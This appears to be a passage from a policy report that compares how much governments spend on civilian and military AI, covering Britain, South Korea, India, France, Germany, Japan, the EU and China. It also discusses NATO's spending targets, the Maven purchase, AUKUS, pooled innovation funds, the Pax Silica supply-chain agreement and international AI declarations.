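The science budget has lost money to defence, but there is no sign so far that the AI budget has. Coe reports that BIST, the department that has since absorbed DSIT, has about £62 billion of capital for the four years and stands to lose around £1 billion. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, confirmed before the Budget that part of the defence money had to come from the former DSIT budget. Most of BIST's capital goes to UKRI, so the research councils are likely to bear much of the cut.

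The department was still working out the details at the end of October, and Coe doesn't expect a clear account until the next spending review, in 2027. The loss is a little under 2% of the £58.5 billion that DSIT had planned to spend on research and development over the same years, but it undoes part of a settlement that the government had presented as a record for research.

If the department spread the cut evenly, the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan would lose about £35 million. The Autumn Budget added £700 million, twenty times as much. On the published figures, civilian AI therefore gains overall, unless BIST takes some of the £700 million from other AI programmes. The Treasury, however, described the sums for the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Fund as additional. The fall in the institute's budget in 2026/27 came from the 2025 Spending Review, not the defence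 plan, and DSIT published it a month before the plan appeared.

The money for military AI has come partly from cuts to roads, energy and other research, including subjects that AI researchers draw on. In a separate decision, UKRI is redirecting £1 billion of its existing funds into "big bets" on priority regional clusters. Both decisions reduce what is left for everything else, so a physics group that loses a grant in 2028 may find it hard to tell which one was responsible.

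## Budgets in other countries and estimates for China

Few governments outside the United States appear to spend most of their AI budget on defence. South Korea, which publishes the fullest figures, gives defence about 4% of its 2027 AI budget, or about 9% if drones and military chips are included. Allocations in India suggest a similarly small share, and those in France suggest a much larger one. Germany, Japan and the European Union publish civilian totals but no comparable military totals. The only figures for China are outside estimates.

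The table uses the narrowest military figure available for each government. A crore, the usual unit of Indian budgets, is 10 million.

| | Period | Civilian AI | Military AI | Defence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2027 budget | ₩15.8tn | ₩0.72tn | 4% |
| India | 2026–27 budget | ₹1,000 crore | ₹100 crore | 9% |
| France | A typical year since 2024 | €0.28bn–€0.5bn | €0.3bn | 38–52% |
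| Germany | 2019–25 | €5bn | No total | Unknown |
| Japan | Fiscal 2026 | ¥387bn | No total | Unknown |
| EU | A typical year, 2021–27 | About €1bn | No total | At most about half |
| China, research only | 2018 | $1.7bn–$5.7bn | $0.3bn–$2.7bn | 5–61% |

### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed a budget of 825 trillion won for 2027 on 2 December 2026, including 72.6 trillion won ($54.7 billion) for defence, according to The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%, surpassing 70 tr-won mark* (2026). Funding for military AI and systems that pair soldiers with unmanned vehicles rises by 45%, from 496.8 billion won to 721.3 billion (about $540 million), according to *내년 국방예산 72조6559억 확정* (이, 2026) in the Seoul newspaper Financial News. This funding has been approved, whereas the Pentagon's figure for the same year is a request.

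On the civilian side, the science ministry has 9.4 trillion won for AI. It requested this amount in September, and 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*, confirms that it was approved in the vote. According to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, this is 57% of all government AI funding, which implies a total of about 16.5 trillion won. Digital Today (2026) gives a total of 9.9 trillion won for 2026.

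| Military spending counted | 2026 | Share | 2027 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and manned-unmanned systems | ₩497bn | 5.0% | ₩721bn | 4.4% |
| AI, robots and drones (wider label) | ₩800bn | 7.8% | ₩1,200bn | 7.1% |
| First row, plus all drones, counter-drone work and military chips | ₩1,176bn | 11.1% | ₩1,552bn | 8.9% |

The shares are calculated on the assumption that the government-wide total already includes the first row. If it does not, the shares would be lower by half a percentage point or less. The last row probably counts some drones twice, which would make its shares slightly too high.

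Defence's share fell on all three measures, even though its AI funding grew quickly, because the government-wide total grew by about two-thirds. Much of the new civilian money is for computing. The science ministry will spend 3.85 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, more than five times the whole military AI budget line. Even without the main computing purchases in both years, the narrow share falls from 6.4% to 5.7%.

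The South Korean government has published three figures for military AI in 2026. In September 2025 the defence ministry proposed 340.2 billion won for AI-based teaming of manned and unmanned systems, up 78%, but gave no full breakdown of its AI work, according to MLex's *South Korea eyes sharp rise in funding for AI projects* (2025). By December 2026 the ministry's figure for the year was 496.8 billion won. The third figure, 800 billion won, comes from the government's 2027 budget proposal, described in 최's *국방비, 73조⋯KF-21 예산 두배·핵잠 예산 첫 반영* (2026). That proposal also lists 170 billion won for robots that find and clear explosives and 50 billion won for an automated guard system on the border with North Korea. Items like these may explain the gap. Parliamentary cuts probably don't explain it, since more than half of the Assembly's cuts to the defence budget reflected a stronger won, which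 made imported weapons cheaper.

The civilian total can grow in the same way. President Lee Jae Myung told parliament in November that spending on AI and chips would nearly double to 21.3 trillion won, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*. *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (Jun, 2026) attaches the same sum to three "megaprojects" in semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI (AI that controls machines such as robots). Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026) lists what the money covers, including new capital for the state electricity and water companies, transmission lines and reservoirs. Power and water together receive about 1.6 trillion won, more than twice the military AI budget line. If the 21.3 trillion won were used as the civilian total, even the widest military figure would make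 up only 7%.

Some funding serves both civilian and military purposes. Part of the science ministry's 0.8 trillion won for its own share of the megaprojects will pay for physical-AI models for both factories and the armed forces. Counting all of that 0.8 trillion as military would double the narrow share to 9%, though most of it is clearly for industry. The defence ministry has also begun 20 projects, worth 40 billion won, to adapt AI already tested by civilians. One example is a Samsung SDS phone from which soldiers can launch drones (Kim, 2026, *Launching Drones via Tactical Phones and Conducting Joint Operations with AI Interpretation*). Defence will also receive part of the up to 2.4 trillion won that the government is splitting between 33 agencies for public-sector AI adoption in 2026, according to Fintech News Hong Kong (2026).

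South Korea's 2026 proposal was 10.1 trillion won, triple the original 2025 budget. Growth this fast can encourage ministries to relabel existing spending as AI. Asia Business Daily's *AI Budget Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026* (2025) reports that the National Assembly's budget office found ten ministries separately running versions of the same programme, and similar overlaps in medical AI and public data. The office also criticised the exemption of some projects from feasibility studies just because they came under the telecommunications heading. The computing purchases are certainly new spending, but it is hard to say how much of the rest is.

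Britain's broad defence share is 57% to 72%, compared with about 9% for South Korea, mostly because South Korea spends far more on civilian AI. It plans to spend about $12 billion on civilian AI in 2027 alone, while Britain has set aside £2.7 billion for four years. The gap in military spending is much smaller. The British armed forces will spend about twice as much a year on AI, targeting networks and drones as the South Korean forces will on the widest measure above. Despite defence's small share of spending, South Korea's national plan for 2026–28, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), lists it as one of 12 priority areas.

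### India

India's main civilian programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion when the cabinet approved it in 2024), according to Down To Earth's *As told to Parliament (February 11, 2026)* (2026). The money covers five years. The defence ministry set aside ₹100 crore a year for the Defence AI Project Agency, which runs AI projects for the forces. The table assumes this allocation has stayed the same.

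| Financial year, ₹ crore | IndiaAI Mission | Defence AI agency | Defence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25, actual | 19 | 100 | 84% |
| 2025–26, original budget | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| 2025–26, revised | 800 | 100 | 11% |
| 2026–27, budget | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |

The 84% is unrepresentative because the mission had barely started and the defence figure is an allocation, which the agency may not have spent in full. The mission's figures come from *India AI Mission* (2026), by Takshashila, an Indian policy institute. They are well below the original plan, with actual, revised and budgeted spending for the first three years adding up to about ₹1,820 crore, 18% of the planned five-year total.

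Even civilian spending is hard to track. Takshashila reports that the mission has disbursed more than ₹1,100 crore in computing subsidies, over 85% of it for Indian generative AI models. The budget shows only ₹819 crore for all the mission's work up to March 2026, so the subsidy figure probably includes awards not yet paid. Subsidising access to processors also costs less than buying them, which helps explain how India passed its GPU target while underspending.

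In an interview with ThePrint, Raman Jit Singh Chima of the digital rights group Access Now called the smaller budget a "reality check" on the mission's ambitions. Chima wanted MPs to ask whether the budget was smaller because priorities had changed or because the programme was proving hard to carry out, and said it was unclear what the allocation covers. There had been talk of raising the mission's total to ₹20,000 crore.

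The defence figure is probably a much worse measure than the civilian one. India's defence budget for 2026–27 is ₹784,678 crore, including ₹219,306 crore for capital spending, according to the Parliament of India. If 0.5% of the capital money bought equipment that depends on AI, that would be about ₹1,100 crore, more than the IndiaAI Mission, and the defence share would exceed half. The agency's ₹100 crore also seems unlikely to cover AI work inside the state's weapons laboratories and arms companies. The laboratories have set up AI groups to add AI features to all their products, and a plan for the companies lists 70 defence-specific projects, according to India Strategic's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology*.

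*India Eyes ₹300 Crore Defence AI Hub* (Kaur, 2026) reports that start-ups including Sarvam AI were discussing a ₹300 crore defence AI centre with the ministry in April 2026. If the ministry spent all of it in one year, on top of the agency's allocation, the narrow share for 2026–27 would rise from 9% to 29%. Sarvam also receives civilian computing subsidies, so the defence ministry could use models that the IndiaAI Mission helped to pay for.

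### France, Germany and Japan

Outside Britain, France is the European country whose defence share is easiest to estimate roughly. President Macron's 2018 AI strategy promised €1.5 billion of public money by 2022, and the military spending law of the time provided about €100 million a year for AI from 2019, or about €400 million by the end of 2022. The defence share is 27% if the €1.5 billion included this money and 21% if it did not.

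The military figure has since tripled. In March 2024 Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, announced a new agency for defence AI with €300 million a year, and the military spending law for 2024–30 sets aside about €2 billion. The state's investment plan, France 2030, has €2.5 billion for civilian AI. The defence share is about 38% if the government spends that money over five years, or about 52% if it spends it evenly from 2022 to 2030. The civilian figure, like the British total, leaves out ordinary research grants, so the true share is probably lower.

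In its 2018 strategy, Germany promised €3 billion for AI by 2025, and it raised this to €5 billion in its 2020 stimulus package. The armed forces do not appear to publish a comparable total, so the defence share cannot be calculated. The civilian money averages about €0.7 billion a year, while Germany's defence budget for 2026, including its special fund, is about €108 billion. Military AI spending would match the civilian average if it took only two-thirds of 1% of that budget. Relying on the AI strategy alone could therefore give a badly wrong picture of the balance between civilian and military AI spending.

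Procurement notices do not solve the problem. Stanford HAI counts $505 million of public AI contracts in Germany and $320 million in France between 2013 and 2024, with 40% of Germany's total awarded in 2024. But it gives no defence share for Germany, France or Britain.

Japan's industry ministry planned about ¥1.23 trillion for AI and semiconductors together in fiscal 2026, which began in April. About ¥387 billion of that was for AI models, data and physical AI. The defence budget of about ¥9 trillion has no matching AI total. The nearest item is roughly ¥100 billion for SHIELD, a network of unmanned aircraft, boats and submarines to defend the coast. Adding SHIELD to the ¥387 billion would give a defence share of about a fifth, and adding it to the full ¥1.23 trillion would give about 8%. Neither is a proper defence share, because the SHIELD figure includes drones that may contain little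 AI and leaves out AI used elsewhere in the forces.

### The European Union

The EU spends about €1 billion a year on AI through its research programme, Horizon Europe, and its Digital Europe programme. By law, Horizon Europe can fund only work focused on civil applications. A separate European Defence Fund pays for military research. It has about €7.3 billion for 2021–27, or a little over €1 billion a year, for everything from armoured vehicles to satellites.

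The fund has no AI line, but even if all of it went to AI, the defence share of the EU's own AI spending would be about 51%. The fund reserves 4% to 8% of its budget for disruptive technologies. A more realistic guess is that AI receives an amount equal to the top of that range, about €83 million a year, which would make the share about 8%.

The EU also offers member states up to €150 billion in defence loans under a scheme called SAFE, which the Council adopted in May 2025. AI and electronic warfare are one eligible category, alongside others such as air defence and large drones. Adding the loans to EU spending would be a mistake because governments must repay them, and because the equipment they fund will also appear in national defence budgets, so a European total would count it twice.

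Headline figures for civilian AI spending can be misleading too. The European Commission's InvestAI initiative, announced in February 2025, has a headline figure of €200 billion, but companies had pledged €150 billion of that. The public part includes €20 billion for a few very large computing centres, which private investors would also help to finance.

The Commission's July 2025 proposal for the 2028–34 budget would move the balance towards defence. It includes about €131 billion for defence, security and space and about €51 billion for digital technology, each roughly five times the current level. The 72% to 28% ratio between them does not measure the defence share of AI spending, because much of the larger sum would go to rockets, satellites and conventional weapons. The member states must agree on the budget unanimously, and they usually cut the Commission's first figure.

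### Estimates for China

China publishes no total for government AI spending, civilian or military, although its 2017 plan covers both. Some outside estimates have been very large. In 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that China spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and expected at least $70 billion by 2020.

Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a study for CSET, tried to test such claims with public documents. They covered government spending on research and development in 2018, and built the total in stages:

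1. They took programmes that publish their projects or budgets, such as the grants of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, and worked out how much went to AI.
2. They extended those proportions to similar research spending for which no project list was available.
3. They made a separate estimate for military research, where China publishes almost nothing, so the result depends mostly on assumptions about how much the armed forces spend on research and how much of it concerns AI.

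| 2018, $ billions | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI research | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Military AI research | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Total | 2.0 | 8.4 |

The high civilian estimate is about three times the low one, and the high estimate for military research is nine times the low one. The defence share is 15% if both figures are at the bottom of their ranges and 32% if both are at the top. But one figure could be low while the other is high, so the share could be anywhere from 5% (lowest military, highest civilian) to 61% (highest military, lowest civilian).

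Acharya and Arnold had only low to moderate confidence in their total. They were more confident that the government was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research, which is still the study's most useful finding. Jamieson's larger figure was for AI systems in general, so it does not strictly conflict with theirs, but people often quoted it as if it were a state research budget.

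In *Harnessed Lightning*, a later CSET study, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) searched about 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from April to November 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. They estimated that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. This falls within the 2019 range, but that range covers research and the later estimate covers equipment, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. The records omit classified purchases, so the estimate can allow for them only by assumption.

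More recent work has better contract data but no new spending total. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related military contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two were newer suppliers from outside the traditional state defence sector. The data are good evidence of who sells AI to the Chinese forces, but they can't be used to estimate the defence share, which requires totals for both defence and civilian spending.

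The civilian estimates have meanwhile become much larger. Bank of America forecast in 2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600 billion to 700 billion yuan that year, with the government providing up to 400 billion ($56 billion). The government figure is at least ten times the 2018 civilian one, partly because the forecast covers buildings, chips and other equipment, whereas Acharya and Arnold counted research.

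State investment funds make China's civilian AI spending even harder to estimate. In January 2025, state investors set up an AI industry fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). The fund buys stakes in companies over many years, so counting all of it in one year would overstate that year's spending.

If China's civilian AI spending is as high as $56 billion, any plausible military figure gives a low defence share. China's official defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan. If AI took 1% of it, or about $2.5 billion, the defence share would be 4%. If AI took 5%, the share would be 18%. The 1% and 5% figures are illustrations, and the official budget leaves out some military research. In the 2018 evidence, the defence share exceeds half only at the extreme end of the range. Recent civilian forecasts make a share that high less likely, though nobody outside the Chinese government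 can rule it out.

### The OECD's count of research projects

A common method for all countries would remove many of these problems. The OECD tried one in *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* (2021), a working paper by Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues. They collected project descriptions and award amounts from public research funders in several countries, searched the descriptions for terms typical of AI research papers, and added up the matching awards to estimate government AI research funding by year and funder.

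This method works better than searching for "AI" alone, because a project on neural networks may never use the abbreviation. It still counts the full award as AI spending when AI is only one tool in a project. It also misses general funding that governments give to universities and laboratories, and the amount of such funding varies a lot between countries. A country that pays for research mainly through block grants will therefore appear to spend little on AI.

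The method misses most military research because defence ministries seldom publish project descriptions. Its totals are best treated as civilian figures, and a low defence share in such a database would mostly reflect how little the ministries release.

The OECD's general research statistics are a crude substitute, because governments report how much of their research budget is for defence. In the United States it is about half. If AI made up the same share of military and civilian research, defence would also account for about half of American AI research, far above the 12% in the award records that Stanford HAI counted for 2024. The two shares probably differ, but it is unclear which is larger. Much of the money counted as American military research goes to testing and finishing particular weapons, which may use less AI than a university computer science department does, but the Pentagon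 has been more eager to adopt AI than most civilian departments.

### The $9.2 billion estimate of military AI spending

News articles and policy papers often say that global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. The 2023 and 2028 figures come from MarketsandMarkets, a company that sells market reports. It estimated sales of AI hardware, software and services for military use, and forecast growth of 33% a year.

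The doubling is doubtful. An earlier edition of the same company's report put the market at $6.3 billion in 2020 and expected $11.6 billion by 2025. If the market had been $4.6 billion in 2022, it would have shrunk by about a quarter in two years before doubling. More likely, the $4.6 billion comes from a different report or definition, and later writers combined the numbers into one series.

Forecasts from competing companies differ widely too. Grand View Research, another seller of market reports, put the military AI market at $9.31 billion in 2024 and expected it to reach $19.29 billion by 2030, or 13% growth a year. At that rate the market would be about $15 billion in 2028, some 40% of what MarketsandMarkets predicted for that year. The two companies' starting figures are close, so they may define the market similarly, but neither publishes enough of its method for an outsider to check.

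National figures provide a rough check on the $9.2 billion. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2024, and the 2021 CSET study put Chinese military purchases at more than $1.6 billion a year. France's budget is now about €300 million a year, and South Korea's was about $370 million in 2026. These add up to a little over $4 billion, excluding Russia, Israel, Britain and any AI that the four governments bought as part of larger systems. A world total of $9 billion around 2023 is therefore believable under a fairly narrow definition, though these figures cannot confirm it.

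The forecast now looks too low, because the Pentagon's 2027 request of $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems is larger than the world market that MarketsandMarkets expected for 2028. Without the reconciliation money, which Congress is unlikely to approve, the request falls to $9.6 billion, still more than the company's estimate of the world market in 2023. Part of the difference is that the Pentagon's figure includes its own data centres, which a count of suppliers' sales might treat as general computing.

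## What international alliances commit their members to

NATO's 2025 pledge to spend 5% of GDP on defence and security is the international commitment most likely to raise the defence share of AI spending, although it includes no target for AI. Other alliances share systems, pool money, protect supply chains or agree on rules, and the public sums involved are far smaller.

| What the alliance does | Main examples | Binding? | Money | Likely effect on the defence share |
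|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets spending targets | NATO's 5% pledge | Politically, with no penalty | National defence budgets | Upwards |
| Shares systems and standards | NATO's Maven system, AUKUS | Contracts are, principles are not | NATO's common funds, national budgets | Slightly upwards |
| Pools money | NATO Innovation Fund | On members that have joined | €1bn | Slightly upwards |
| Protects supply chains | Pax Silica | No | Mostly industry ministries and companies | Slightly downwards |
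| Agrees rules | OECD, G7, UN, AI summits | Almost never | Very little | None visible |

### Spending targets

In June 2025 in The Hague, NATO's 32 members each pledged to invest 5% of GDP a year by 2035 (NATO, 2025). At least 3.5% is for core defence, and up to 1.5% is for related purposes such as critical infrastructure, networks, innovation and the defence industry. Allies agreed to submit annual plans for reaching the 3.5%, and will review the balance between the two parts in 2029.

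NATO cannot fine a member that misses the target, so allies rely on pressure. In June 2026 Hegseth announced a six-month review of American forces and bases in Europe, and made America's "annual NATO dues" conditional on other countries' spending, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). If Hegseth meant NATO's common funds, little money is at stake. The funds came to about €4.6 billion in 2025, and the American share is 14.9%, or roughly €0.7 billion. The review of troops and bases is a much more serious threat. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, was vaguer when reporters asked about members without a clear plan, saying of convincing them, "We have ways to do that" (Cook and Fraser, *NATO chief demands allies present credible plans to reach defense spending targets*, 2026).

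Spending on military AI easily qualifies as part of the 3.5%. NATO (2026) defines core defence spending as a national government's payments specifically for its own armed forces, those of other allies or the alliance as a whole. Research counts, even if it never leads to any equipment. A project that serves both civilians and the military counts only for its military part, and only if the government can measure or estimate that part. An army's targeting software would count in full. If a science ministry paid for a supercomputer and the army used a tenth of it, the government could count about a tenth of the cost. NATO's statistics do not show AI spending separately, because they divide spending into equipment, personnel, infrastructure and other.

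Civilian AI and digital infrastructure might count towards the 1.5%, because the list includes networks and innovation, but the limits are unclear. In September 2025, Table.Briefings' *Security-related expenditure* reported that a four-page NATO document left the definition vague. Six months later, Marks and Arnold (2026), of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, still called the definition "opaque" in *Sustainability for Resilience*.

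Analysts have proposed definitions that would treat AI quite differently. The Atlantic Council's *NATO needs to define the substance of its 1.5 percent pledge* (2026) recommends counting private as well as public spending. It would include military uses of AI and consider including internet data centres. Marks and Arnold would count a project only if it adds measurably to a country's resilience, supports its role in NATO's defence plans, and uses government money or state-directed private investment. A commercial data centre would probably fail at least one of those tests. *NATO’s 1.5 Percent Infrastructure Target* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, gives priority to transport, ports and replacing Chinese telecoms equipment. It warns that politicians may relabel domestic projects as security spending.

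The choice of definition matters because the sums are large. The Atlantic Council puts 1.5% of GDP for all the allies except the United States at about $390 billion a year. Spending 1% of that on AI would come to $3.9 billion, more than ten times what France's armed forces spend on AI in a year.

Governments have probably relabelled some spending already. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) predicts that 17 allies will meet the 1.5% guideline in 2026, nine years early. Governments are unlikely to have started that much new work in a year, so much of what they report is probably spending they had already planned. Outsiders cannot easily check this because NATO's official figures leave out progress on the 1.5%, according to *Defence Spending* (2026) by the Estonian think tank ICDS.

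Spain's 2025 budget is an example of how a target can move money between categories. In April that year Pedro Sánchez, the prime minister, announced an extra €10.471 billion to raise security and defence spending from 1.4% of GDP to 2%, the target NATO set in 2014. According to La Moncloa's *Presentation of the Industrial and Technological Plan for Security and Defence* (2025), about €3.26 billion of this, or 31%, was for a mix of encrypted military communications, satellites, radars, civilian and military cybersecurity, cloud computing, 5G, AI and quantum computing.

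The government took €1.3 billion of the money from the cybersecurity part of Spain's recovery plan, a mainly civilian programme that the EU helped to fund after the pandemic. An analyst who went by the headings would count this as a shift from civilian to defence spending, even if officials had changed little about the projects.

Spain has not said how much of the €3.26 billion was for AI. If a tenth was, that would be about €330 million, compared with roughly €750 million a year in Spain's 2024 AI strategy, and defence would make up about 30% of the two combined. Under NATO's definition, only the military part of the plan's civilian cybersecurity work should count, so Spain's total depends partly on how its officials estimated that part.

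The Hague target may raise the defence share of government AI spending less than its size suggests. ICDS reports that the European allies and Canada expect to spend 2.53% of their combined GDP on core defence in 2026. Reaching 3.5% would be a 38% increase. If AI kept the same share of military budgets and civilian AI spending grew in line with GDP, a defence share of 10% would rise to 13%, and one of 50% to 58%. For a bigger rise, the armed forces would have to spend a larger part of their budgets on AI, which the pledge does not require.

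### Shared systems and standards

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in July 2024. Both versions are based on six principles for responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The allies have endorsed these principles, but no court or inspector enforces them. The revised strategy, which NATO has published in summary, contains no budget.

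NATO's 2024 AI strategy could affect national budgets through the alliance's defence planning process, which gives each member a list of forces and equipment to provide. In the strategy, NATO promises "measurable steps" to build AI into allied forces through commitments in that process. An ally that accepted such a commitment would have to pay for it out of its own defence budget. The lists are classified, so it is hard to tell how much AI they include.

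The strategy also covers testing and interoperability, the ability of different countries' systems to work together. NATO wants common standards, assessment templates and a network of test centres. In January, NATO (2026) added an Alliance Digital Strategy with shared principles for secure and compatible digital systems. At their July summit, allied leaders reported in NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) that they were building "an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models", but gave no cost for either.

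NATO's largest known step in AI so far is its purchase of Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines data from many sources for commanders, and NATO's version went to Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), published by NCIA, the NATO agency that bought the system, dates the deal to 25 March 2025. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, published by the defence publisher Janes, reports that NATO members agreed to buy without competition and finished in six months, one of the alliance's quickest purchases. NATO did not disclose the price, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

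NATO's Maven Smart System reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026, and the alliance's security board has cleared it for NATO's classified network. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) describes a platform that can run any AI model, including those of France's Mistral and America's Meta. In a 2026 exercise, NATO staff used it to automate the script and the opposing side's moves. The choice of models makes NATO less dependent on any one model company, but the alliance still depends on Palantir for the platform itself.

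When a NATO agency buys AI for the alliance's headquarters, the purchase can be missing from national records. NATO normally pays for its headquarters' systems from common funds, to which members contribute roughly in proportion to national income. Each member counts its contribution as defence spending, but an analyst searching British or American contract databases for AI would not find the purchase, because the buyer is a NATO agency.

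NATO's members probably influenced its choice of Maven more than the alliance influenced what they bought for themselves. NATO's military headquarters told Rozouvan that Maven was "active and proven" in nine member countries before the alliance's own version came into use. Britain's MoD was already a Palantir customer when it signed its £240.6 million agreement with the company, nine months after NATO bought Maven, though being able to exchange data easily with NATO may have been one attraction. Countries that have not yet chosen a system now have a stronger reason to choose Palantir's.

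AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States formed in 2021, takes a more experimental approach to AI. Its best-known part will give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and a second part, Pillar II, covers advanced technologies including AI and autonomy. In April 2023 the three countries tested a mixed swarm of air and ground vehicles at Upavon, in the south of England. The vehicles used AI to find and track military targets, while the teams retrained models during flight and exchanged them between countries. That December, defence ministers announced that all three would use common algorithms on their P-8 patrol aircraft to process data from each other's sonobuoys, the floating sensors that listen for submarines.

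The treaty that the three AUKUS governments signed in August 2024 covers nuclear propulsion but not AI. The main legal change for AI is a US exemption, in force since September 2024, that allows much defence technology to pass between the three countries without individual export licences. Pillar II has no large common fund like NATO's. Each country pays for its part from its own defence budget, so adding a separate AUKUS figure to the three national totals would count the same money twice.

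### Pooled money

NATO has two bodies that support new technology companies. The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) runs competitions in which companies develop dual-use technology for defence and security problems. The NATO Innovation Fund buys stakes in start-ups. NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026) describes the €1 billion fund as the world's first venture capital fund with several governments as investors.

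Membership of the NATO Innovation Fund is voluntary. Twenty-four allies put money into it when it started, but the United States, Canada and France did not. The fund has €1 billion for 15 years, or about €67 million a year, which is less than €3 million for each member. UK Defence Innovation alone has about seven times the fund's annual amount to spend each year. The fund also invests in quantum technology, new materials, space and other fields, so only part of its money goes to AI.

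All of this money would normally count as defence spending, even though the companies often sell to civilians too and some could receive money from a national AI programme. Governments may get their money back, as they may with Britain's Sovereign AI Unit.

NATO's other schemes are mostly meant to direct national or private money. Under the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which leaders endorsed in The Hague, allies aim to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months. The Innovation Scale-Up Package, from the Ankara summit, includes a public list of what allies need, an appeal to private investors, and a scheme to give companies access to factories, particularly civilian ones. A joint programme with Ukraine has up to €50 million for technology that Ukrainian forces need urgently.

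The Multilateral Defence Mechanism might eventually handle much larger sums. Britain, the Netherlands, Finland and Poland reported "significant progress" on it on 6 July 2026 and want to establish it by 2027, according to Reuters' *Britain, Netherlands, Finland, Poland say they are making progress on defence plan* (2026). *Storbritannia, Nederland, Finland og Polen inngår forsvarssamarbeid*, from the Norwegian news agency NTB, describes it as one of several competing schemes to draw private capital into rearmament. Another is the Defence, Security and Resilience Bank, for which Canada hoped to present about ten founding countries in Ankara.

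The mechanism has no effect on anyone's AI budget yet. The four governments planned to move to the next phase in the autumn, with any other countries that wanted to join. If the mechanism begins to borrow or lend for equipment, analysts will need to avoid counting the same purchase twice, as with the EU's SAFE loans.

### Supply chains

Pax Silica is an American-led agreement on the materials and equipment that AI depends on. The State Department launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025. Members promise to cooperate on supply chains from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and to reduce their dependence on suppliers that could cut them off for political reasons. The declaration is not legally binding and provides no money.

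Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed with the United States at the start. The Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, took part in the meeting without signing. Later members include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which joined in January 2026, and India, which joined in February.

Most of the public money for these aims comes from industry ministries, so it counts as civilian. Japan's ¥1.23 trillion plan for AI and semiconductors would fit the declaration well, but Japan had been subsidising chip factories for several years before the declaration. If membership persuades governments to spend more on chips and data centres, the extra spending will lower the defence share, even though the argument for it is about security.

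The United States also offers packages of AI technology to other countries. Under President Trump's July 2025 order on AI exports, groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, cybersecurity and applications. The Commerce Department chooses which proposals to support, and those selected get priority for existing American loans and guarantees. Foreign governments have no duty to buy, and the effect on the defence share of their AI spending would depend on which ministry bought the package.

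The United Arab Emirates received its first large approval for advanced American chips before it joined Pax Silica. In November 2025, when Pax Silica did not yet exist, the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. It gave the same allowance to HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia. Access to the chips depended on an American export decision and on talks between the governments. The Emirates joined Pax Silica two months later, which may have made later approvals easier.

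The chips went to companies, so neither deal appears in a defence budget. But both companies have close links to the state, and G42 has worked on surveillance and with Chinese suppliers, which was one reason American officials took so long to approve exports. A count of AI spending by defence ministries would not capture such security concerns.

### Rules

International rules on AI are almost all voluntary. The OECD adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in 2019 and updated them in 2024. They are recommendations on matters such as transparency, safety and respect for human rights. The G7's Hiroshima Process produced a code of conduct in 2023 for organisations that develop advanced AI, and the OECD collects reports from companies that choose to follow it. Neither the principles nor the code commits governments to spend money.

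Two series of international summits have added declarations, one on AI in general and one on military AI.

| Summit | Subject | Who endorsed the main text | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Military AI | About 60 countries, including the US and China | Israel |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI safety | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | – |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI safety | 27 countries and the EU | China |
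| Seoul, September 2024 | Military AI | About 60 countries, including the US | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI in general | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | US, UK |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Military AI | 35 of 85 countries present | US, China |
| Delhi, February 2026 | AI in general | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | – |

Support for the general declarations has grown as they have moved from catastrophic risks towards the benefits of AI and access to it, while support for the military texts has fallen. The A Coruña declaration asked for human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. The American military's own rules already cover several of these modest requests, so the United States probably refused to endorse the declaration more from reluctance to accept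 international commitments than from objections to its content. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, compared the position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants limits but fears that a rival will ignore them.

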